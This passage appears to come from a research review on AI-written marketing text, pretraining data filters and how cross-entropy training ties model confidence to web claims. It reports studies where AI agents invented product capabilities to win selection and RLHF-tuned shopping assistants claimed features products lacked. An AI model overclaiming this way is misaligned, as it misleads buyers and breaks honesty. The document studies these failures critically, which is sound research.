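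In a direct comparison, AI-generated and AI-assisted sites had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, against 0.34 for the others. Some of that gap may reflect what the sites are for, because machine-written sites are more often commercial and sales pages are positive whoever writes them. The sentiment model was also trained on tweets and scored only the first 500 characters of each page, where a sales page is likely to have its slogan.

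The result for factual errors bears most directly on calibration, but it is easy to read too much into it. Dolezal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extract up to five verifiable claims from a page. Its instructions were to leave out opinions, predictions and vague statements, which excludes puffery by design. Human annotators then searched for evidence and gave each claim one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence or conflicting evidence. Only refuted claims counted as errors. If a page called a cream "clinically proven" and the annotator found no trial, the claim would fall under "not enough evidence" and leave the error rate unchanged.

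The sample for this test was also so small that the test would probably have found no significant correlation even if false claims were twice as common on machine-written pages as on human-written ones. Fifty annotators each checked five articles, or roughly 250 sites according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Spread over the study's 33 months, that is about eight sites and at most 38 claims a month. If 10% of claims on human-written pages were false and 20% on machine-written pages, an increase in the machine-written share from zero to 35% would raise the overall error rate from 10% to only 13.5%. With 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by about 5 points. If the machine-written share rose steadily, the expected correlation would be about 0.2, but with 33 monthly figures, a correlation has to reach about 0.34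 to be significant.

The test could have detected a large rise in plainly false statements across the whole web, and it found none. According to The Decoder, Dolezal told a reporter that AI could still be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims". That possibility is more relevant to marketing text, but the test could not measure it.

The Pew Research Center counted how often wording typical of AI text appeared on English pages published after ChatGPT's launch, and reported the results as averages per 10,000 words.

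| Feature | First half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Words typical of AI text | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Most of the increase in AI-typical words came in 2023, and the rate has changed little since early 2024. The list of 27 words and phrases includes several that inflate importance, such as "crucial", "pivotal" and "essential", and some typical of brochures, such as "boasts" and "vibrant". It has no standard hedges such as "may" and no boosters such as "definitely" or "proven". The counts therefore show that a recognisable style is spreading, but they don't measure overclaiming, because a page can use every word on the list without stating anything more firmly than its evidence allows.

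### When models write to win customers

Unlike web surveys, laboratory studies can check claims against a known product record. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write better sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning pitch, and another also taught them to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked pitches for a separate set of products against the original descriptions.

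Misrepresentation rose in all four comparisons, but from a very low base. For Qwen it went from 0.91% of pitches to 1.43% with the first method and 1.27% with the second. For Llama it went from 2.28% to 2.41% and 2.60%. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%. There was one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, so the largest increase was about five extra misleading pitches. That increase came with almost no gain in simulated sales, so this experiment only weakly supports the idea that optimising for sales produces false claims. About 98% of the pitches passed the check even after training, but the check looked for misrepresentation, so pitches that passed could still contain puffery.

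Competition can have a much larger effect. After measuring the vendors' descriptions, Tang and colleagues gave each data tool an AI agent that could rewrite its description 19 times. The agent's only instruction was to get the tool selected more often by buyers, which were also AI agents and chose on the basis of the descriptions alone. It received a real record of the tool's output, the rival descriptions and figures for how often buyers had chosen each tool.

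| Overclaimed fields per description | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' originals | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rewritten by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.9 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Rewritten by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.6 | 4.4 |

All five models made the descriptions less accurate. With four of them, most of the added fields did appear in the record the agent had seen, so much of the inaccuracy came from generalising from one good example. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the exception, and about half of the fields it claimed did not appear in the record. Its agents also copied the most successful rivals until the descriptions no longer distinguished good tools from bad ones. Buyers then mostly chose the first tool listed, and their success rate on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%.

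Adding one sentence that asked the agents to claim only what their tool returned made the exaggeration mild. How much a model overclaims therefore depends on the model and its instructions, and most web publishers don't disclose either. The agents also rewrote their descriptions over nineteen rounds with sales figures in view, which is more pressure than an ordinary product page gets, and the inflated descriptions appeared only in the simulation.

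Telling a model not to change the facts doesn't always work. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), researchers asked a model to make companies' climate disclosures look greener without changing the facts, and several rewrites contained invented actions and emissions figures. Others replaced useful information with platitudes, which makes a text vaguer without making it false.

### Confident answers without evidence

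A model can also overclaim because it has learned to give answers people like. Liang and colleagues tested shopping assistants before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards answers people rate highly. A user asked for a feature, and the researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest product. When Llama-3-8B had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it made the same claim in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards.

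They also measured how closely the assistant's claims followed its own probabilities:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement, $y$ is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. Liang and colleagues call the measure the Bullshit Index. It is near 0 when the model's claims closely follow its probabilities and near 1 when they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. In other words, its wording had become overconfident while its answer probabilities had not obviously got worse, although the paper does not report a standard calibration measure such as ECE.

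The assistants were small models from 2023 and 2024, trained to satisfy users immediately, and they gave their answers in private conversations. A seller who used such an assistant to write a web page could publish similar claims, but the experiment did not test this.

A science summary can overclaim without a single booster. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for three ways of broadening a study's conclusions: dropping a quantity, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, "the treatment helped 60% of the patients in this trial" might become "the treatment helps patients", a version that a seller of health products could easily want.

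The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same medical articles. The comparison covered GPT-4 models and DeepSeek but no Claude models. In a separate test on abstracts, six of the ten models drew broad conclusions significantly more often than the originals, while GPT-3.5 and three versions of Claude did not. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request. The researchers checked only whether the source had stated the broader conclusions, not whether they were justified. All the machine summaries were produced for the experiments, and the newest models date from early 2025.

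### How far the premise holds

Human-written marketing plausibly overclaims in its wording. Influencers use far more boosters than hedges, and university press offices favour boosters too. It is much less certain that the factual content is often false. The one measured baseline is mostly accurate, but it covers only 20 short descriptions of data tools, and buyers can quickly find out whether such a tool works. Sellers of sleep supplements have more room to exaggerate because buyers can't check their claims as easily.

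There is good evidence that machine-written marketing text is more cheerful, but only weak evidence that it is more often false. Most of the pitches and rewritten descriptions in these experiments stayed close to the product record. Models can also add unsupported claims at scale, particularly when they compete for buyers under instructions that don't mention honesty. To find out whether accurate or unsupported copy is more common on the web, researchers would have to check a sample of published product pages against records of the products, and no known study has done so.

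## What filters keep and what they remove

Overconfident product pages can affect a language model only if they end up in its training data, and developers discard most of a crawl before training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto apply one widely used filtering recipe to a sample of Common Crawl and keep 2.1% of the tokens. Filtering this strict could remove nearly all AI-written marketing text, but it could still increase that text's share of the training data if it removes an even larger fraction of everything else.

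### One product page, step by step

Suppose the maker of the Tarn, the invented steel bottle falsely advertised as dent-proof, asks a language model for a full product page. The model writes 600 words of fluent text on 20 lines: 12 paragraphs of sales text, three headings, and five bullet points listing capacity, weight and other specifications. On the website, a menu, a price and an "Add to cart" button surround this text.

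The pipeline first extracts the main text with tools such as Trafilatura, which drop most of the shop's buttons and keep the sales text. These tools can also leave in unwanted text. On a Hewlett-Packard shopping site, He and Govindan found that Trafilatura had kept the disclaimers in the footer. To catch such leftovers, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) adds rules for short lines. The rules cut phrases such as "items in cart" and discard the whole page if the flagged lines contain more than 5% of its words. If 12 words of shop text remained on the Tarn page, they would make up 2% of its words and the page would pass. On a listing with only a 100-word description, the same 12 words would make up 11% and the page would fail. The rule therefore removes shop pages with little text but keeps long sales prose, which a language model can produce at almost no cost.

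Next, a small classifier estimates how likely the text is to be English. Only 28.2% of the tokens in the sample that Mohri and colleagues used passed this step, but the Tarn page passes easily.

Rule-based filters then check surface features of the text. C4, an early dataset built from Common Crawl, excludes pages with fewer than three sentences and lines that don't end in punctuation, according to *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025). DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model require at least two uses of common words such as "the", "of" and "with", and reject pages with too much repetition. Dolma, an open dataset of three trillion tokens, uses both kinds of rules. *LP Data Pipeline* (2024) lists thresholds for English text, which we can use to score the Tarn page if we assume that its headings and bullet points are short lines without closing punctuation.

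| Property | Threshold | Tarn page |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | At least 5 | 20 |
| Share of lines that start with a bullet point | At most 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Share of lines that end in closing punctuation | Above 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Share of short lines | Below 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Share of lines that end in an ellipsis | At most 0.3 | 0 |

The page easily passes every test, and its scores would be the same if the steel really didn't dent. C4 and Dolma even make the page less informative by deleting lines without closing punctuation, which on this page are the headings and specifications. This removes the capacity and weight, which a reader could check, but keeps all 12 paragraphs of sales text.

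Developers know about this weakness. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes the training of a Turkish language model, reports that rule-based filters miss grammatical but worthless text, such as gambling pages, advertising and search-engine bait. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that curation keeps documents for their format without checking whether the content is correct.

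Deduplication is harder on marketing text, provided that the text is copied word for word. A common method, MinHash, estimates how much two pages overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short word sequences on the two pages, the overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

A 600-word page contains 596 five-word sequences. If another shop copies the Tarn page unchanged, $J$ is 1 and the pipeline drops one of the copies. If the shop asks a model for a fresh version, the two pages might share only 60 sequences. Then $J$ = 60 / (596 + 596 − 60), or about 0.05, which is far too low for the pages to count as near-duplicates. Both pages stay in the data, along with their claim that the steel doesn't dent. Before language models, a retailer who wanted a product description had to copy the maker's or pay a writer. Now a model can paraphrase the maker's description cheaply, which makes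 this filter less effective against repeated claims.

Deleting repeated lines removes slogans. *LP Data Pipeline* compares lines within each website and deletes advertising phrases that appear on page after page, such as an offer of free delivery. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a similar method used by Meta removed cookie warnings and menus but also some frequent high-quality text. Neither method removes a claim that is worded differently each time. FineWeb, a large open dataset, removes near-duplicate pages within each crawl but not between crawls, so a product page that stays online for a year can enter the data several times.

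### What a real crawl loses

When preparing sites for their detector of machine-written text, He and Govindan recorded how many pages they lost at each step. Their pipeline uses Dolma's rules, so the counts also show how many real web pages a filter designed for training data removes.

| Pages left after each step | Common Crawl, 2020 to July 2026 | Bing results for how-to searches |
|---|---|---|
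| All pages | 50.31 million | 3.34 million |
| English main text | 92.1% | 84.7% |
| At least 200 tokens | 32.0% | 49.9% |
| Dolma's rules | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| No more than half shared with other pages on the site | 20.7% | 39.6% |

The minimum length requirement removes far more pages than any other filter. Some shops' pages are too short because Common Crawl doesn't open pages in a browser. If a site loads its product descriptions with a script, little of its text reaches the archive. Among pages that are long enough, 85% of those from Common Crawl and 89% of those from search results pass Dolma's rules.

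The detector labelled 8,526 Common Crawl sites as machine-written, most of which had a financial incentive. It needs 15 surviving pages to label a site, so these sites had at least 127,000 pages between them that had passed Dolma's rules. Ordinary quality rules therefore don't keep machine-written commercial sites out of training data. Whether machine-written pages pass more often than human ones is unknown, because the detector never labelled sites with too few surviving pages.

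### How developers train quality classifiers

The quality classifier is the only filtering step that comes close to sorting pages by purpose. Developers train it on examples of good and bad text, and their choice of examples largely determines whether it keeps the Tarn page.

To build FineWeb-Edu, its developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They then trained a small classifier to predict those scores and ran it on all of FineWeb. The pages that scored high enough make up FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb's 15 trillion. Meta used the same approach for Llama 3, with ratings from an earlier model, Llama 2. The Tarn page would probably get a low score because it only advertises a bottle. A page on the same website titled "How vacuum insulation works" might score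 well, even if it ended with the claim that the Tarn's steel doesn't dent.

DCLM-Baseline, the dataset that Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built in *DataComp-LM*, selects pages with a classifier that scores their resemblance to good examples, instead of using ratings. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) lists these examples. Some come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-generated instructions and responses for training assistants. The others are questions and top-rated answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The bad examples are random web pages. The classifier therefore gives high scores to pages that read like helpful answers. Mohri and colleagues found that this classifier and further deduplication together kept about a sixth of the text that had passed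 the rules.

The classifier is a fastText model, a very simple kind of text classifier. Each word $w$ has a list of numbers $\mathbf{v}(w)$, and the score of a page with $n$ words is

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\mathbf{u} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{v}(w_i)\right),$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is a list of weights and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training sets $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ so that good examples score near 1 and bad ones near 0. Developers can include short word sequences as extra "words", but the score is still an average over vocabulary. Changing "the steel doesn't dent" to "the steel dents" on a 600-word page would hardly move it. A fastText model can pick up that a page sounds like a brochure, but it has no way to tell whether the brochure is right.

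For GneissWeb, an IBM dataset, Emami Gohari and colleagues used the DCLM classifier and another that they trained on 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half bad. Of the 200,000 good examples, 190,000 came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by the language model Mixtral. The other 10,000 were web pages that a larger Mixtral model had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational quality. The bad examples were web pages that the same larger model had rated 1 or 2.

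GneissWeb combines these scores with other measures, including readability. The readability formula adds the number of words to the number of words with three or fewer characters, then divides by the number of sentences. Lower scores mean easier text, and the filter removes pages that are too hard to read for their subject. The short Tarn advert scores about 16, while a text averaging 30 words per sentence, ten of them short, scores 40. This measure therefore doesn't remove punchy sales copy. The full recipe keeps about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, which makes it much more permissive than FineWeb-Edu or DCLM.

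### Whether classifiers favour machine-like prose

If most of the good examples in these training sets are machine-written and most of the bad ones are human-written, a classifier could learn to score machine-like prose as high quality. AI-written marketing text would then score higher because of its style.

GneissWeb's added classifier is the clearest case. Suppose that people wrote all of its bad examples and its 10,000 highly rated web pages. A rule that called every machine-written document good and every human one bad would then label 390,000 of the 400,000 training documents correctly, or 97.5%. If such a simple rule works that well, training puts little pressure on the classifier to learn a subtler notion of quality. DCLM's classifier has a weaker version of the problem, because its good examples include answers that people wrote on Reddit. FineWeb-Edu's rated pages all came from the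 web, but Llama 3 rated them. Language models tend to give higher ratings to text that resembles their own, so Llama 3's ratings may have favoured fluent machine-written pages.

The effect may not be large. Mixtral's textbooks differ from web pages in subject and format as well as authorship, and a vocabulary-based classifier may respond mainly to words such as "chapter" and "concept", which a page about a bottle doesn't use. Mixtral also dates from 2023, and models from 2026 may not write much like it. The Tarn page could be fluent and machine-written without resembling a textbook.

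No known study has tested the hypothesis directly, although the data to do so exist. He and Govindan built 328 sites by asking language models to rewrite human-written pages. Scoring the original and rewritten versions of each page would show whether the same content gets a higher grade in a model's prose. Researchers could also compare the GneissWeb quality labels that Common Crawl has published for its pages and hosts with the output of a machine-text detector. They would have to compare pages on the same subject, since machine-written sites are more often commercial.

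Developers could also keep a filter from using authorship as a shortcut for quality. In *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3 Sonnet to write both good and bad examples for a filter that scores documents combining images and text. They asked for factual errors in one type of bad document. When a model writes nearly all the examples at every quality level, authorship is a poor guide to the label. The 4,000 human-written examples are all good ones, so any remaining bias should favour human writing.

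### What educational scoring takes out

Even if educational filters favour machine-like prose, they also penalise commercial subjects. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by FineWeb-Edu's developers, which found that the filter favours education, history and science and removes entertainment, business and travel. The filter must therefore also remove a good deal of AI-written marketing text.

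Most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter may come from the kinds of page it selects. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages by topic and format, then reproduces the filter's mix of topics and formats, without scoring individual pages for quality. This mix alone retained up to 84% of the filter's improvement in model performance. The filter removes a confident sales page because it is a sales page, and it may also remove an accurate, cautious guide to business insurance because of the kind of page it is.

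What matters for training is how often promotional AI-generated pages survive compared with everything else. If they make up a share $\pi$ of the crawl and the filter keeps a fraction $k_p$ of them and $k_o$ of other pages, their share after filtering is

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi k_p}{\pi k_p + (1-\pi) k_o}.$$

In a hypothetical crawl, 10% of pages are promotional and AI-generated, and a filter keeps 10% of the other pages. If it keeps 3% of the promotional pages, their share falls to about 3%. If it keeps 15% of them, because it gives more weight to tidy prose than to subject, their share rises to about 14%. The published keep rates cover whole datasets, so nobody can yet say whether a real filter would lower or raise the share. FineWeb-Edu's topic bias makes a fall more likely, but the effect of GneissWeb's milder filter is harder to predict.

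Filtering probably also changes which kinds of promotional pages remain. A filter for educational value removes plain sales pages most easily and is least effective against educational articles published by sellers, such as a supplement company's guide to sleep. This could affect calibration, because these guides present their claims in the same tone as a textbook.

### An audit of commercial bias

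To look for such pages, Idahl and colleagues trained three small language models, called propella-1, to label documents on 18 properties. One property, commercial bias, has five levels. The bottle examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Informs without promoting anything | An encyclopedia article on vacuum flasks |
| Minimal | Mentions products but stays objective | A balanced review of six bottles |
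| Moderate | Mixes promotion with useful information | A bottle maker's blog post on cleaning flasks |
| Heavy | Mostly promotion, with some information | A "comparison" that praises the Tarn in every paragraph |
| Pure marketing | No real information beyond the promotion | A sales page for the Tarn |

The instructions for assigning a level cover tone, purpose, calls to buy, and whether the text mentions alternatives and drawbacks. The last criterion can help identify misleading omissions.

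The researchers used these labels to audit Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA dataset with more permissive filtering. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues object that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM remove 90% of the data. They combine several classifiers to sort pages into quality tiers and rely less on rules. Their dataset has 4.4 trillion tokens of original web text, plus 1.9 trillion that models generated.

Idahl and colleagues labelled 10,000 documents from each of the five tiers. Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but even the "high" tier contained documents with heavy commercial bias or pure marketing. Promotional text can therefore get a top grade from a modern combination of classifiers. They also released labels for 155.7 million documents from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, which anyone can use to break down the promotional pages by subject or website.

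The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the labels. They checked propella-1's labels on 3,000 documents against those of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, and not against human judgement. The largest version reached an agreement score of 0.779, where 1 is perfect, but this is an average over 17 properties. Other large language models supplied most of the labels for training propella-1, so it could make the same mistakes as Gemini 3 Pro. For instance, if language models tend to read polished advertorials as neutral, the two models would often agree on the wrong label.

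The scale also doesn't measure overclaiming. A brochure counts as pure marketing even if the maker's tests support every claim in it, and a false claim written in the voice of an encyclopedia may count as unbiased. The labels don't identify who wrote a page either, so humans could have written the promotional documents in the top tier. Most importantly, Idahl and colleagues have not trained a model on data filtered with their labels.

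### When no filter is the best filter

For models with enough computing power, Mohri and colleagues challenge the usual case for filtering, which assumes that bad text makes a worse model. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on each, often for many passes over the data.

| Training data | Share of tokens left |
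|---|---|
| Unfiltered sample | 100% |
| Common-word rule only | 50.4% |
| Repetition rule only | 45.3% |
| English text only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

With little computing power, models trained on the unfiltered sample performed worst. But after enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) performed better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. Performance was measured by loss on three other collections of text. Loss is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually follow.

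Models need more training on larger samples before unfiltered data gives better results than filtered data. To outperform a model trained on data filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, a model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating from these results, the researchers estimate that unfiltered data from the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would become the better choice at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations of training. That is roughly 2,000 times the $5 \times 10^{26}$ they cite for the largest training runs and ten times what one forecast expects by 2030, so developers still have good reason to filter for now.

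The researchers explain the result with a simple mathematical model. A large network may be able to handle "bad" data in parts that don't interfere with the rest. They consider a linear model of rank $r$, roughly the number of separate patterns it can store, that must learn several tasks at once. Its lowest possible squared error, beyond unavoidable noise, is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2,$$

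where $\rho$ is the number of separate patterns in the data and $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_\rho$ measure their strength, in descending order. A small model has to leave out the weaker patterns. Once $r$ reaches $\rho$, the sum is zero and extra tasks cost nothing.

This proof assumes that the inputs for different tasks don't overlap, so the model can always tell which task it faces. Obvious sales copy might come close to meeting that condition, but a false claim in a neutral buying guide doesn't, because true claims appear in the same setting. Mohri and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect models to tolerate strange text but to learn errors from text that gives wrong answers, for example if a model reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen.

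Researchers argue that text contradicting correct answers is rare in Common Crawl. For questions from four academic subjects, they searched for documents with matching keywords and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, biology and genetics, between 12 and 16 documents supported the answer for every one that contradicted it. In world religions, none contradicted it. These results are reassuring about exam questions, but product claims could be very different, because most pages about a particular product may come from its sellers, whereas thousands of people without a commercial interest write about astronomy.

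The experiment also leaves open the effect of AI-written marketing text, because its pool contains only pages crawled before 2023, when the web held very little AI-generated text. The researchers write that it is unclear whether a larger amount would be harmful, and they did not measure calibration. Still, if their forecast is right, developers with more computing power will have a reason to loosen their filters as the machine-written share of the web rises.

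### Filtering as a remedy

If promotional text does harm calibration, the obvious remedy is to remove it, and Idahl and colleagues suggest using their labels to filter out marketing that "may degrade model objectivity". The labelling is fast enough to be practical. Their largest model can label a million documents in about ten hours on a single H100, a processor common in AI data centres. The Turkish project used a slower model's decisions to train a fastText classifier, which processed 8,880 documents a second and agreed with the slower model 94.4% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the classifier is accurate, because the slower model exactly matched the ratings it learned from in only 70.7% of cases.

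The larger problem with removing marketing pages is that useful facts are lost with them. A seller's page is often the best source, and sometimes the only one, for a product's weight, ingredients or compatible parts. Deleting the Tarn page removes the false claim about dents, but also the true claim that drinks stay hot for 12 hours. Filters would also remove company histories, service descriptions and software feature lists. Accuracy on questions about products and businesses would probably fall, and calibration could also get worse, because a model trained on fewer facts about bottles won't necessarily express less confidence when answering questions about them.

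Removing only pure marketing pages would lose little information if the labels are right, since that level is defined as having nothing useful beyond the promotion. However, a labelling model may put pages with useful specifications in that level. Extending the filter to heavy bias would catch more disguised advertising but also remove more facts. A single threshold would affect languages unevenly, because commercial bias was one of the two properties that varied most between the six European languages that Idahl and colleagues compared. Removing only pure marketing is easier to defend than the broader filter, although it misses the promotional guides that look most like reliable sources.

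Developers can also remove parts of a page. For *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini label the lines of 20,000 documents, then trained a classifier to find low-quality lines in a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb. Small GPT-2 models trained on the cleaned text did better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and reached their targets sooner with up to 25% less data. This suggests that the cleaning doesn't harm a small model's general ability, but HellaSwag doesn't test product knowledge or calibration.

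*UltraX* (2026) has a language model edit each page, with instructions to remove adverts, search-engine keywords, prices and "Add to cart" buttons, preserve factual content, and keep anything doubtful. This saves far more product knowledge than dropping whole pages, but it would also preserve many false claims. On the Tarn page, an editor that followed these instructions would delete the price, though it is correct, and probably keep the sentence about dents, because it reads like a fact about the product.

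## How next-word prediction turns what pages assert into what a model believes

Pretraining trains a model to predict the text that remains after filtering, whether or not that text is true. If the filters keep the sentence claiming that the Tarn's steel doesn't dent, the model learns to predict that sentence, even though the steel dented in the maker's test.

Researchers often write that a model "believes" a claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use the word in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* to mean that the model behaves as if the claim were true. In a base model, the closest measurable counterpart is the answer probability.

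### Why the loss rewards matching the text

Pretraining minimises a quantity called the *cross-entropy loss*. For a model that gives probability $q(x)$ to a text $x$, when the training text contains $x$ with frequency $p(x)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log q(x).$$

The loss is high when the model gives low probability to text that is common. Suppose that nine out of ten statements about whether a new steel bottle is dent-proof say that it is. If the model gives "dent-proof" the probability $q$, its average loss on these statements is

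$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -0.9 \ln q - 0.1 \ln(1-q).$$

Raising $q$ reduces the loss on the nine statements that affirm the claim but increases it on the one that denies it. The two effects balance where the slope is zero:

$$-\frac{0.9}{q} + \frac{0.1}{1-q} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 0.9.$$

| Probability given to "dent-proof" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 |

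The same steps work for any frequency, so the probability that minimizes the loss always equals the share of statements that affirm the claim. Exaggerating that share raises the loss, so a model that assigned 0.99 would do worse than one that assigned 0.90. But an accurate probability also raises the loss where the text is wrong. If only 40% of new steel bottles are dent-proof, a model that assigned the accurate probability of 0.40 would have more than twice the loss of one that matched the web's 0.90.

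A loss with this property is called *proper*. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the real probability of the outcome. The outcome is rain for a weather forecaster, but for a language model it is the next piece of text, so a proper loss calibrates the model to its corpus. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* calls a language model "a statistical model of how people have written about the world".

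A proper loss doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression, a simple method that can only fit an S-shaped curve, minimises a proper loss but is still badly miscalibrated. They also prove that for a *strictly* proper loss such as cross-entropy, which only the real probability minimises, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its probabilities would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues apply this idea to language models. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss. A large network should be able to learn such a simple correction, so pretraining should remove the error.

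Their tests support this. Across more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models, nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, and size made little difference. Base models that reasoned at length before answering maths questions were underconfident. Calibration also tends to get worse after post-training, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues identify as the root cause of miscalibration in the models they tested.

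These tests compared confidence with correct answers, not with the content of web pages. Web pages probably match the correct answers for trivia and school maths, as they did for the academic questions that Mohri and colleagues checked, but they may not for products that are written about mostly by sellers.

The argument from cross-entropy is also less reliable for long passages than for short answers, because a model that predicts each token well can still drift from real text as it generates more. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured the effective number of words that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was choosing among at each step. The number was about 24 on real text but rose to 61 as the model continued its own output.

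### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

Even a corpus without a single error would not make a calibrated model truthful. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. To *hallucinate* is to generate a plausible falsehood. In its simplest form, their theorem states that with at least 99% probability

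$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. Miscalibration is the distance between the model's probabilities and a version of them calibrated to the training distribution. Suppose a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear exactly once, there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, and miscalibration is 0.02. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 17% of what the model generates about such facts will be false.

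Statisticians have shown that if 20% of the facts in a sample appear only once, roughly 20% of new documents will state a fact that the sample doesn't contain. A calibrated model trained on that sample therefore has to assign about 20% probability to statements that aren't in the sample. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are vastly more numerous, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

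The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change, and each contains at most one arbitrary fact.
- Every fact in them is true.
- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A weaker version of the theorem relaxes this.
- The model writes without a prompt.

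Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". They expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once.

A model can be well calibrated and still write false statements. For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday can give each date a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but any date the model then writes will almost certainly be wrong. Later training may encourage such guesses if its grading gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

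Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that, under similar assumptions, a model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. They therefore argue that calibration isn't the real cause. They also point out that the framework has no notion of truth beyond the text, because it counts anything the source of the documents can produce as a "fact". If that source were a web full of adverts, "the steel doesn't dent" would count as a fact, and a model that repeated this false claim about the bottle would be calibrated and, by this definition, free of hallucinations.

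The theorem covers facts that appear only once in the training data, but sellers repeat their claims, so it doesn't show that marketing text harms calibration. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that appear several times. Repeated errors fall under "garbage in, garbage out", which Kalai and colleagues mention as another cause of mistakes but don't analyse.

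### A product claim that is true 40% of the time

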